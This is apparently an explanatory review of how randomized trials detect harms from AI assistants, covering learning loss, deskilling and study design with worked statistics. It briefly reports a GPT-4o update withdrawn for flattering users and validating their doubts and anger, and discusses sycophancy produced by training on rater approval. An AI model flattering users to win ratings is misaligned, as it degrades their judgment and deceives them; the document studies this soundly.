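# Randomized field trials as a way to detect harms from helpful-seeming AI assistants

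## Offline tests, field trials and how their results are read

An AI assistant is a conversational system that answers questions, drafts text or code, or suggests what to do. People often do better work with one, but that doesn't show how it affects their own skill and judgment. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) found that Turkish high-school students who practiced mathematics with a plain chat version of OpenAI's GPT-4 earned practice grades 48 percent higher than students without it. When they later took an exam without the assistant, their grades were 17 percent lower than those of students who had never had it.

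Finding the second result required a trial that randomly assigned students to use the assistant or work without it, followed by an exam that everyone took without it. Testing GPT-4 on its own could not have revealed this result, because it concerns what the students could do without GPT-4. Asking the students whether they liked the assistant would not have revealed it either.

### Types of study

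Evidence on these harms comes from six types of study. Listed roughly from least to most like ordinary use, they are offline evaluations, laboratory or online experiments, randomized field deployments, staggered rollouts, A/B tests and observational studies.

In an offline evaluation, developers test a model on stored prompts or simulated users, and its outputs don't reach real users. Most often they use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. Such tests are cheap and repeatable, and a company can run them before release. They can show how often a model answers correctly or agrees with a false statement in the prompt, but not what a person then does with the answer. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience running studies of AI's effect on human performance. Their paper, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, argues that benchmarks alone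 predict real-world effects poorly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's offline evaluations as a proxy for usefulness. That makes them a surrogate measure, a quick and cheap measurement used in place of the outcome that matters.

In a laboratory or online experiment, researchers recruit people, set them a task and decide at random who gets the assistant. They control nearly everything, including when the assistant is taken away. *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) argues that this control makes the laboratory very good at securing the conditions for a causal claim. But the setting is artificial. Participants know they are being studied, and they may have little in common with the people who will use the product. The researchers also choose the task. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025)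 points out that laboratory participants concentrate on a single task and receive a tool that suits it, whereas workers have to discover for themselves which parts of their job the tool improves. *Field experiments* (Harrison and List) warns that what looks like control may be the opposite if the setting is artificial to the people in it.

A randomized field deployment, or field trial, gives an assistant, or one version of it, to randomly chosen people in their ordinary study or work and compares them with the rest. Dillon and colleagues ran one between September 2023 and October 2024 with 7,137 workers at 66 firms. Half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside the email, meeting and document programs they already used, and nobody told them what to use it for. A trial like this captures people forgetting the tool, misusing it or forming habits around it. But it is only as informative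 as its outcome measure, the quantity on which the researchers compare the groups. Microsoft's logs recorded hours spent on email but not what the emails said, so the trial could detect whether people worked faster but not whether the quality of their work fell.

In a staggered rollout, an organization gives the tool to different groups at different dates and compares those who have it with those still waiting. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, used this method to study 5,172 customer-support agents, who resolved 15 percent more issues per hour with an assistant. If the organization randomizes the order, the rollout is a randomized trial. If managers choose the order, researchers must assume that early and late groups would have changed in the same way without the tool, and a manager who starts with the most enthusiastic team breaks that assumption. In either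 case, the comparison ends when the last group gets access, which makes harms that build up slowly harder to detect.

An A/B test is a company's randomized comparison of two product versions on live users. The users are going about their normal use of the product, often unaware of any test, so the setting is very natural, and the causal comparison is sound. The weakness is usually the outcome measure. The measures OpenAI lists are thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of usage. In April 2025, an update to its GPT-4o model did well on most offline evaluations, and users in the A/B test liked it, but the company began withdrawing it within days of release because it flattered people and validated their doubts and anger. Instead of relying on ratings, a company could randomize versions and then test its users' knowledge, but that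 requires reaching them outside the product.

Observational studies record ordinary use without assigning anyone to a condition, and they can be very large. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) contrasts the Anthropic Economic Index, built from more than four million assistant conversations, with controlled learning studies, which range from tens of participants to about a thousand. The conversations show which tasks people bring and what output they take away, but not whether those people can do more or less on their own afterward. Even when an observational study measures that ability, the people who chose the assistant may differ from those who did not in ways that affect the outcome.

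The size of the measured effect also depends on the type of study. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed estimates of how much generative AI raises productivity and found gains of roughly 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments. Gains were generally lower in natural experiments, where researchers rely on chance differences in timing or access instead of random assignment. The tasks also differed, so the type of study does not explain the whole decline, but laboratory results are a poor forecast of workplace gains. Harms may not shrink in the same way, because some, such as the loss of a skill over months of real use, would not appear in an experiment that lasts an afternoon.

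### Why random assignment permits a causal claim

Each person in a trial has two possible scores: the one she would get if the researchers offered her the assistant, written Y(1), and the one she would get if they did not, written Y(0). The effect of the offer on her is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe it, because she lives through only one of the two. Researchers can, however, estimate its average over everyone in the trial, which statisticians call the average treatment effect:

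average treatment effect = average of Y(1) − average of Y(0)

The effect of offering the assistant is estimated as the average score of the group with the offer minus the average score of the comparison group. This comparison is valid only if the two groups would have scored alike, on average, under the same conditions. Random assignment justifies that assumption. A coin toss is unrelated to a student's ability, motivation or free time, or to traits that nobody thought to measure, so the groups differ in these respects only by chance, and chance differences matter less as the trial grows.

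Comparing people who chose to use an assistant with people who did not can get even the direction of its effect wrong. *The GPT Surprise*, by Nie, Chandak and colleagues, reports a 2023 field trial in a free online programming course. The trial offered a course version of GPT-4 to 3,581 randomly chosen students and withheld it from 2,250. The offer lowered exam-taking by 4.3 percentage points: 44.1 percent of all students with the offer, including those who ignored it, took the optional exam, against 48.4 percent of the comparison group. Comparing users with non-users would have suggested a 21-point increase instead, because among students with the offer, 62.4 percent of those who used GPT-4 took the exam, against 41.1 percent of those who did not. The users had attended more class sections before GPT-4 arrived and were probably keener to begin with.

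Randomization alone does not make a trial's estimate valid. List names further conditions: one person's assignment must not affect another's result, people must actually receive what the researchers assigned them, and the researchers must measure everyone's outcome, or at least not lose more people from one group than from the other in ways that bear on the result. Even then, the estimate applies only to the people and setting of the trial. List gives the example of a retailer whose experiment on customers in Atlanta in 2026 does not establish what customers in Phoenix will do in 2030. Assistants change faster than shoppers do, so a 2023 trial of GPT-4 does not establish the effects of later assistants.

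### Reading the size of an effect

In a hypothetical trial, a school picks half of its students at random and offers them an assistant for a term of mathematics practice. At the end of the term, all the students take the same exam without the assistant.

| | Offered the assistant | Not offered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average practice score | 80 | 60 | +20 |
| Average exam score, no assistant for anyone | 44 | 50 | −6 |

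Exam scales differ between trials, so researchers often restate a difference in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If it is 15 points on this exam, the effect is −6/15, or −0.4 standard deviations. With bell-shaped scores, the average student in the group with the offer would score at about the 34th percentile of the comparison group.

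The same result is also a drop of 12 percent, since 6 is 12 percent of 50. The 17 percent in the Turkish trial is also a relative drop, and readers cannot compare it with an effect in standard deviations without knowing how widely the grades spread. Effects in standard deviations have the weakness that the same loss looks larger in a more uniform class. If the standard deviation were 10 points, the six-point loss would be an effect of −0.6.

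A larger trial estimates such a number more precisely. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with the researchers they interviewed, and the median study had 110 participants. If the school's trial had 110 students in two equal groups, its 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, would run from about −11.6 points to −0.4. With a thousand students, it would run from about −7.9 to −4.1. Even if the true harm were six points, a trial of 110 would fail to reach statistical significance nearly half the time, so a finding of "no significant harm" in a small trial is weak evidence that there is no harm.

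### The effect of the offer and the effect of use

The −6 is the effect of being offered the assistant, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect. It averages over students who used the assistant and students who never opened it. Suppose 70 percent used it, nobody in the comparison group did, and the offer made no difference to those who ignored it. The whole loss then falls on the 70 percent, and the effect of use is

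−6 / 0.70 ≈ −8.6 points

As a check, if 70 percent of students lose 8.6 points and 30 percent lose nothing, the average loss is 6 points. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide from a network of researchers who run field experiments, uses the same method, dividing an effect of 40 by a share of 80 percent to get 50. If some of the comparison group use the tool anyway, the divisor becomes the difference between the two groups' rates of use. That version also requires that nobody avoids the tool because they were offered it.

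A school deciding whether to make an assistant available needs to know the effect of the offer, because it cannot count on every student taking it up. A student deciding whether to use the assistant needs something closer to the effect of use, although that estimate describes only the people whom this particular offer moved to use it, and a stronger push would have moved different people. The distinction matters for detecting harm because, when few people take up the offer, the average effect can be small even if the effect on users is large. Dividing the effect of the offer by the share of people it moved to use the assistant adds no evidence, because this increases the uncertainty by roughly the same factor as the estimate.

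The assumption that the offer affects only users is the weak point, and it probably failed in the programming course. Only 14.2 percent of the students with the offer used GPT-4. Dividing the 4.3-point fall in exam-taking by 0.142 gives a fall of 30 points among users, from about 93 percent to 62 percent. This is hard to believe, since fewer than half of the comparison group took the exam. More likely, the email announcing GPT-4 discouraged some students who never used it. Nie and colleagues suggest that the announcement may have made programming jobs look scarcer.

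The researchers consider the assumption reasonable for exam scores, and they estimate that using GPT-4 raised users' scores by about 6.9 points, with a 90 percent interval from 0.3 to 14.1. This is only weak evidence of a benefit, because the result is not statistically significant after they correct for the number of tests they ran, and they had to predict scores for the majority of students, who skipped the exam.

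Dillon and colleagues faced a milder form of the problem. Offering workers Copilot cut their email time by 1.3 hours a week on average. For workers who became regular users because of the offer, using Copilot in at least half of the weeks, the estimated reduction is 3.6 hours. But over 90 percent of workers offered Copilot tried it at least once. If occasional users also saved time, the 3.6-hour estimate is too high, because the calculation counts their savings as regular users' savings.

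### Measuring people with the assistant and without it

If the school in the example had recorded only practice scores, it would have reported a gain of 20 points and no harm. Practice scores measure assisted performance, which is how well a person does while the assistant is available, whereas the exam measures unassisted performance, which is how well the same person does once it is gone. Fan treats the two as different quantities, drawing on an older distinction in the science of learning between performance during practice and the change that lasts afterward. Either can rise while the other stays flat or falls, so even a precise measurement of assisted performance can't replace a measurement of unassisted performance.

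The exam alone would not have been enough either. A six-point loss could come from an assistant that gave wrong answers or wasted the students' time, or equally from one that solved every problem correctly and left the students with nothing to practice. Practice scores separate these cases, since the first kind of assistant would have lowered them and this one raised them by a third. The difference matters because a more accurate model might fix the first problem but could easily make the second one worse.

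In the basic design, researchers therefore assign the assistant at random, measure work done with it, remove it, and give both groups the same test under the same conditions. Fan would include new kinds of problems in that test and add a delay, to check that what students learned carries over and lasts. Estimating the effect doesn't require a test before the trial, because random assignment already makes the groups comparable, but an earlier test shows whether the group with the assistant learned less or got worse. Suppose that group averages 44 on the final exam and the other group averages 50. If both had averaged 40 at the start, both learned something, but the group with the assistant gained 4 points and the other gained 10. If both had averaged 47, the group with the assistant finished 3 points below where it began.

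Researchers also have to ensure that students take the unassisted test without AI help, which is easier in a classroom than online. Nie and colleagues found no exam questions in the transcripts of the course's own assistant, but they could not check whether students had used the public ChatGPT.

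## When help that pleases the user counts as harm

A lower score on an unassisted exam shows that a student can do less alone. Whether that harms her depends on whether she needed or wanted to do the work alone, which the score doesn't measure. Researchers have to decide before a trial which losses count as harms.

### The definition

An assistant's help affects three things, and it can improve one while worsening another. The first is the user's satisfaction, which companies record as ratings and repeat use. The second is the quality of the assisted result, such as an essay, code or a practice grade. The third is the user's skill, judgment and relationships with other people afterward.

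Misaligned helpfulness is help that raises a person's satisfaction or improves the assisted result, but leaves her worse off afterward, against her own longer-run interests. "Worse off" means worse off than she would have been with no assistant or with a different version of it. Help that teaches a student something still meets the definition if she would have learned more without it and had reason to want that. A loss she has no reason to care about doesn't count, even if a test clearly detects it.

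Even within a single task, users can prefer help that makes their judgment worse. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human abilities, describes designs that deliberately slow people down before they accept an AI recommendation. These designs reduced overreliance, but users liked them less.

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, trace part of the problem to training. Developers commonly ask people to rate or compare answers, then train the model to produce the kind that raters prefer. Raters judge an answer before it has had any later effect. Collecting feedback over a longer period does not necessarily help. Developers of recommender systems, which choose what people see on video and social media sites, went from optimizing for clicks to optimizing for long-term retention, but people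 can keep returning to something that does them no good. Denton and colleagues base this argument on other people's studies and do not estimate how much harm comes from training on ratings, which they say is only one of several causes.

Misaligned helpfulness differs from error because it can occur even when every answer is correct. It also differs from misuse, in which the user wants something that harms someone else, such as a convincing fraud letter. A single act can involve both. If a student breaks the rules by handing in an essay written by an assistant, her university considers it misuse, but not learning the material also harms her, and that harm is misaligned helpfulness.

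Sycophancy is one form of misaligned helpfulness. A sycophantic assistant pleases the user with unwarranted affirmation or flattery, which harms her judgment or, if the assistant takes her side in a quarrel, her relationships. But an assistant can also do harm without flattery, for example by doing a student's homework, so testing only for sycophancy would miss much of the harm.

### Two views of the user's interests

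Losing a skill may be a fair trade if the person gets something she values more. It may be a free choice if she knew she would lose the skill and accepted that. It is clearly a harm if she ends up worse off by her own standards without having accepted that outcome. The difficult case is when she knowingly accepts a loss that leaves her worse off, and people disagree about what an assistant should do then.

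One view gives priority to the user's present request. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a March 2026 account of the company's rules for its models, says they should follow applicable instructions even when some people might disagree with the result, because "we value human autonomy and intellectual freedom." A practical argument is that an assistant knows little about the user's life, so its guesses about her deeper goals will often be wrong, and she bears the consequences of a wrong guess immediately.

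The other view appeals to the person's considered goals. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, distinguishes a user's immediate desires from her final goals. It accepts reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection." It also calls paternalism disrespectful and warns against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, so the two companies are closer than the contrast suggests. Denton and colleagues add that standards of well-being differ between people and cultures, which gives reason to doubt any single long-run target.

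Researchers can't observe what a person would endorse on reflection, but they can get closer to it by asking participants before the trial which skills they want to keep or gain, and then measuring those skills.

### Four hard cases

Someone who has used a calculator for twenty years may no longer be able to do long division. On either view this looks like a fair trade, because she wanted the answer and few people would give up their evenings to relearn the skill. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025), which discusses deskilling among doctors, separates a practical reason for regretting a lost skill from an ethical one. The practical reason depends on how likely the tool is to fail, for how long, and how urgent the task is, and a broken calculator is seldom an emergency. The ethical reason applies where using the skill is valuable for its own sake. That may be true for someone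 who enjoys arithmetic, but she has probably kept doing it.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculator use improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. This is evidence that a tool need not erode the skill it replaces. But calculators are a weaker precedent for general assistants than they seem, because a student using a calculator still decides what to calculate, and an assistant can take over that decision too. Fan cites an analysis of 574,740 student conversations with Anthropic's assistant in which students delegated creating and analyzing far more than simpler kinds of thinking.

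A traveller who photographs a menu and asks for a translation has made a free choice, and she loses nothing because she never knew the language. She would find a vocabulary exercise irritating and slightly insulting. Askell and colleagues treat code in the same way. Someone who asks for code might not want to learn to write it, but the situation changes if she has said that she wants to improve. It can also change without a new request. If the traveller has settled in the country and still talks to her neighbors through the app five years later, she may be missing out on learning the language and making friends. That would be a harm if she had hoped for both.

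The student who wants the answer tonight and the degree next year has two conflicting goals of her own. Giving her the answer may well be right on any particular night, since she may already understand the topic or have work in the morning, and one problem will not decide her degree. But the same reasoning may hold every night. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, observes that repeated delegation erodes the skill even though each instance may be reasonable.

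Knowing about the harm does not reliably protect her either. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, cite work by Poulidis and colleagues showing that learners ask for too much help even when they understand the long-term harm. The choice may also become harder to reverse, and so less free, over a school year. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which lost skill is a switching cost that people face when they stop using AI, and that grows the longer they have used it.

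If a student asks an assistant for every answer and then fails exams she wanted to pass, she has been harmed, even though she asked for the answers. Calling this a harm is not paternalistic, because the degree was her own goal. Refusing to give her an answer might be paternalistic. Asking whether she wants a hint or a solution would respect both her wish for an answer and her wish for the degree, though it would cause some annoyance.

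People who use calculators can accept getting worse at arithmetic, but a professional who must later check the assistant's work still needs the skill she is losing. If help is judged by the user's present request, she can reasonably ask for a finished draft to meet a deadline, and losing some skill may be a fair trade if she is about to retire. On reflection, though, she probably also wants to be able to answer for the work she signs.

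Workers often don't choose whether to adopt AI. In *The Augmentation Trap*, Caosun and Aral (2026) model a decision-maker who foresees the loss of skill and still rationally adopts AI. In their model, as summarized in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), the worker ends up worse off over her lifetime than she would have been without AI when the decision-maker has a shorter time horizon than she does, or when the firm ignores what the skill is worth to her. A manager who expects to move on in two years can therefore make a decision that is sensible for the manager but harms the worker.

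### Why checking an assistant takes skill

Singh and colleagues report that, as of 2026, AI generates about three-quarters of new code at Google and engineers approve it. An engineer who approves code has to recognize mistakes that look like good work, which takes much of the knowledge needed to write the code. That knowledge fades without practice, and engineers get less practice when the assistant writes the code. As Denton and colleagues point out, heavy use may therefore weaken the expertise people need to supervise the assistant.

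The argument is weaker where checking work is much easier than doing it. Running a set of tests, or verifying a formal proof with software, doesn't require the skill that produced the work. Somebody still has to know whether the tests cover the right things, but that may take fewer people.

A more serious objection is that human checking can make results worse. Riva and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. This weakens the case for having a person check every decision, especially where the AI performs better. Someone still needs to be able to take over when the AI is unavailable or the work falls outside what it handles well.

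Even then, the person may not need to be an expert. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, note that the human skill required can be small or zero if an independent second checker remains or the organization can safely delay the decision. Skill alone is not enough either, because experts also defer to faulty automated aids. The argument is strongest where errors are serious and hard to spot, no independent check exists, and the decision cannot wait.

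### The stock of skill and its renewal

Fan distinguishes people using a skill they have largely developed from people still developing it. The same person can be in both groups, like an experienced programmer learning an unfamiliar library. Large records of AI use come mostly from skilled workers, so they mainly show people using skills they already have. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's productivity gains come mainly from experts who developed their judgment before AI, and that the gains may not outlast those experts.

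Gan and Gan give a simple accounting rule for the skill needed to check work:

K′ = qK + u

K is a person's current stock of skill, q is the share that survives to the next period, and u is the new skill that practice and training add. If a person has 100 units of skill and 90 percent survives, she needs 10 new units each period to stay level. Deskilling occurs when someone who already has the skill adds too little to replace what fades. Never-skilling occurs when the stock starts near zero and u stays too small to build it.

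An assistant can reduce u by removing the effort through which people learn. Fan draws on research into "desirable difficulties" such as recalling information, monitoring one's own work and correcting mistakes, which make practice feel harder but often make learning last longer.

The problem is worse when training takes time to work. Suppose 10 percent of skill fades each period, new training takes four periods to have any effect, and an organization needs 100 units of skill throughout an outage of its automated checker. It must start with about 137 units, because 100 would shrink to 73 before the training helped.

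Gan and Gan also simulate organizations that choose how much practice and training to pay for alongside an automated checker. With the weakest of three checkers, people and software together catch 86.8 percent of errors, and people alone catch 75.0 percent when the checker first fails. With the strongest, they catch 99.3 percent together, but people alone catch 21.5 percent when it first fails. A very good checker leaves few errors for people to catch, so the organization stops paying to maintain most of their skill. Organizations start rebuilding that skill as soon as the checker fails, and after ten periods the gap between those with the weakest and strongest checkers has narrowed to about six percentage points.

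Giving up the skill is a fair trade if errors arrive evenly, because the organization with the strongest checker misses 8.8 percent of errors averaged over working periods and outages, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest. If errors cluster in outages, the trade could be a bad one. Requiring enough skill to catch half of all errors during any outage would raise the first organization's costs by about 15 percent. The parameters are illustrative, so these percentages show that such a pattern is possible but do not predict its size in any real workplace.

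### A model in which output rises and skill falls

Singh and colleagues model the same problem for one worker and her employer. The worker's unaided skill is s, the share of tasks she completes correctly alone. The assistant's capability is α, the share it completes correctly when it works, and it fails with probability π. The employer chooses h, from 0 to 1, which is how far the worker stays involved in the task. While the assistant works,

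assisted output = α + δh(s − α)

where δ measures how much her involvement changes the result. For a worker who is less accurate than the assistant, involvement lowers output today. It also changes her skill:

next period's skill = s + Γ(α − s), with Γ = (1 − π)[φπh − γ(1 − h)]

The term with φ is learning and the term with γ is erosion. If Γ is positive, she closes part of the gap between herself and the assistant, and if it is negative, she falls further behind. Her skill holds steady when learning and erosion balance, at

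h = γ/(φπ + γ)

A hypothetical worker gets 50 of 100 tasks right alone, while the assistant gets 80 right and fails 10 percent of the time. With δ = 0.4, φ = 2 and γ = 0.2, the balance point is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.2), or 0.5.

| Worker's involvement (h) | Output while the assistant works | Average output, including failures | Unaided skill next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 77 | 74.3 | 47.3 |
| 0.50 | 74 | 71.6 | 50.0 |
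| 0.75 | 71 | 68.9 | 52.7 |

An employer who looks only at output will choose the top row, where the worker produces 74.3 correct tasks instead of 50. If the assistant's capability then rises to 85 and her involvement stays at 0.25, average output rises to 77.8 in the second period, but her unaided skill falls from 47.3 to 43.9 by the end of it. The employer would not see this decline in the output figures until the assistant failed.

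A more reliable assistant can make it harder for a worker to keep her skill. If the assistant fails 5 percent of the time instead of 10, the involvement needed to preserve her skill rises from one-half to two-thirds, because she gets fewer occasions to work alone. A worker whose routine was just enough to keep her in practice would then start to lose skill, even though neither she nor her employer had changed anything.

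In the model, workers who are at least as good as the assistant keep their skill, so it cannot represent an expert who gets worse by relying on a weaker tool. It is uncertain whether this happens to experts. Gan and Gan discuss a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of procedures before AI-assisted detection came into use and 22.4 percent afterward. The study was observational, so changes in effort or in the patients could explain some or all of the drop.

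### When skill does not fall

In the model of Singh and colleagues, skill does not fall if the worker's involvement stays at or above the balance point. In Gan and Gan's accounting, new practice and training must at least replace what fades, but the practice can come from simulations and cases worked without the assistant instead of from the job. Riva and colleagues emphasize that a person can also hand over a task and keep the practice that matters to her. For example, a lawyer who lets software format her footnotes still has to construct the argument.

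The product's design does not guarantee any of this. Fan distinguishes the help a product offers from the thinking the user does. A user can click passively through hints or take apart a complete answer to check it. If an employer raises h by requiring a worker to approve every output, and she approves without reading, the formula will overstate how much practice she has had.

Some professions already require regular practice. In the United States, a licensed nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status, and must pass an annual operating test. An airline pilot needs three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days. It is easier to count practice than to show that it works, and regulators sometimes struggle even to count it. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines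 to have pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later government auditors found that the agency was poorly equipped to determine how often they did.

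## Learning loss among students given AI tutors

Students do practice problems to gain a skill, not because anyone needs the answers. If an AI assistant solves the problems for them, they may learn less than they would have without it. Randomized studies have found this learning loss with some AI tutors, no loss with others, and gains with several.

### The Turkish mathematics trial

The Turkish high-school trial found a learning loss with one version of its AI tutor but not with another. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the 2024 working paper by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes the trial's full design. In autumn 2023 the researchers assigned about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11, with nearly 1,000 students, to three conditions. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, covering about 15 percent of the term's mathematics in total. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then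 students worked on practice problems and took a closed-book exam in which each problem closely resembled one they had just practiced. Both the practice and the exam counted toward their grades, and graders from outside the school marked the papers.

The conditions differed only during practice. Control classes worked from textbooks and notes. Other classes also had laptops running GPT Base, a chat window where GPT-4 was told to help with the problem on the screen. The remaining classes had GPT Tutor, which used the same window but gave GPT-4 the correct solution, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the full solution. The school assigns students to its ordinary classes at random, so the students in the three groups differed only by chance. The main analysis leaves out the honors classes, which the school fills differently.

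| | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score, no assistant (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The scores for the two AI groups are the control average plus the estimated effect. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127 percent and GPT Base raised them by 48 percent. The 17 percent exam loss with GPT Base was 5.4 points, or about 0.2 standard deviations. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 1 to 10 points, so the trial is better evidence that a loss occurred than of its size. The researchers had also registered in advance a simpler comparison that did not adjust for earlier grades, which gives a loss of 3.5 points, or 11 percent.

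Students who used GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high in practice as students with a textbook, but the two groups' exam scores differed by 0.4 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

GPT Tutor both withheld answers and had the correct solutions, so either feature could have prevented the loss. The solutions mattered because GPT-4 was often wrong. The researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It answered correctly 51 percent of the time, used a wrong method 42 percent of the time and made an arithmetic error 8 percent of the time. Students might have done badly on the exam because they had learned wrong methods.

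The researchers matched each exam problem to the practice problem it resembled. On problems where GPT-4 more often used a wrong method, students with GPT Base scored lower in practice but did not do detectably worse on the matching exam problem. Arithmetic slips lowered practice scores about as much as wrong methods did, even though a high-school student who reads the working can often catch a slip. Both results suggest that students copied answers without following them. The evidence is not conclusive, however. On problems that GPT-4 always got right, the estimated exam loss is 3.5 points, which is most of the total loss but is not statistically significant on its own.

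The chat logs also suggest that students copied answers. In the last session, students asked for the answer or repeated the question in 62 percent of their opening messages to GPT Base. By then, students using GPT Tutor most often opened with an attempted answer.

Students did not notice the loss. In surveys after each exam, those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less or performed worse than the control group. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam, but they had not. Both groups were willing to give up more exam time than the control group for the assistant's help.

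Bastani and colleagues published the study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. It covers one subject at one school, and students took the exam minutes after practicing, so it measures what they learned in a single session rather than what they retained over a year. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the team had tested a single tool with fairly simple instructions (*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, 2026).

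### Withdrawing the assistant without warning

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with an assistant that made almost no mistakes. The researchers recruited 1,222 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and randomly gave about half of them GPT-5 in a sidebar. GPT-5 already had each problem and its solution, so participants could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. After a series of fraction problems or reading questions, the sidebar disappeared without warning and everyone was given three more problems to work on alone. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a measure of giving up.

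| Final three problems | Solved, after using GPT-5 | Solved, control | Skipped, after using GPT-5 | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with GPT-5 could pass that test without knowing any fractions. This rule removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the GPT-5 group, which left more weak participants in the GPT-5 group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a test everyone took before the assistant appeared. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples that disappeared when the assistant did. The gap in correct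 answers shrank from 17 points to 6, or 0.2 standard deviations, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

The second experiment is therefore good evidence that people solve fewer problems after losing the assistant, but weaker evidence that they give up more often. The clearest remaining evidence that they give up more often comes from the reading experiment, which had only 168 people after exclusions.

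People who could already do simple fractions are unlikely to have lost the skill in a quarter of an hour. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder. The procedure may also explain part of the gap. Participants saw the correct solution whenever they submitted a wrong answer, so the control group, which made more mistakes, saw more corrections and may have learned from them. The experiments cannot separate these explanations. They also don't show whether the effect lasts beyond the session, or whether it would appear among people with something at stake, since participants received the same pay however they performed.

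At the end of the second experiment, participants with GPT-5 reported how they had used it. The 61 percent who had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, and the 27 percent who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this difference is not strong evidence that hints are better than answers. The 12 percent who had not used it at all solved 89 percent, 12 points more than the control group. The assistant can hardly have caused their higher score, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The same may be true, to a lesser degree, of the people who asked for hints.

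### Help on demand over twelve weeks

Students who know that too much help harms their learning still ask for it. The evidence comes from *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025), a field trial of chess training by Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani. Glessmer (2026) reports in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that 216 chess club members, about half of them 18 or younger, trained at home for 12 weeks. They played against a chess program set to their level. According to the study's *Research platform overview*, everyone received automatic tips at critical positions, and one randomly chosen group could also ask the software for the best move.

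The group that could ask for help improved by 30 percent and the other group by 64 percent, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. Players used the extra help sparingly at first, but by the end of the three months they were asking for a move every three or four turns. Yet one player told the researchers that "using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Strong players overused the help too, though people who played for enjoyment did so somewhat less. The gap in skill remained when the researchers retested players some weeks after the training.

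Both groups in the trial got better at chess, but neither trained without AI, so the trial does not show that help on demand is worse than no help. It shows that players learned less with help on demand than with a different version of the same product, which is the comparison a developer can act on. The tutor was specialized chess software, so players could not ask it to talk them through a position as they might ask a chatbot. The trial is still important because it lasted long enough for players to learn to limit their use of help, yet they used more over time.

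### Tutors that raised scores

Kestin and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized study in a Harvard physics course. Students learned more, in less time, with an AI tutor designed around teaching principles than in an active-learning class, where students work through problems during the lesson instead of only listening. The class was a demanding comparison because active learning is also meant to make students think.

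However, the study compared two ways of being taught, whereas the Turkish trial compared two ways of practicing. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, point out that such a comparison measures a tutor's value relative to the alternative, not its absolute effect on learning. Students with the tutor could also set their own pace, which may have helped regardless of the AI. Kestin told Barshay, a reporter for *The Hechinger Report*, that AI is good at introducing new material because that requires little knowledge of the individual student. He saw promising signs for AI help with basic homework problems, but not with advanced ones.

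In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) report an online mathematics experiment with 274 participants. Scores rose by 17 percent with help written by ChatGPT and by 1.85 percent with no help. Gains with help written by human tutors did not differ significantly from those with ChatGPT's help. In *Tutor CoPilot*, a randomized trial by Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), AI gave suggestions to human tutors instead of helping students directly. The tutors then asked more probing questions, and students of the lower-rated tutors became 9 percentage points more likely to master a topic.

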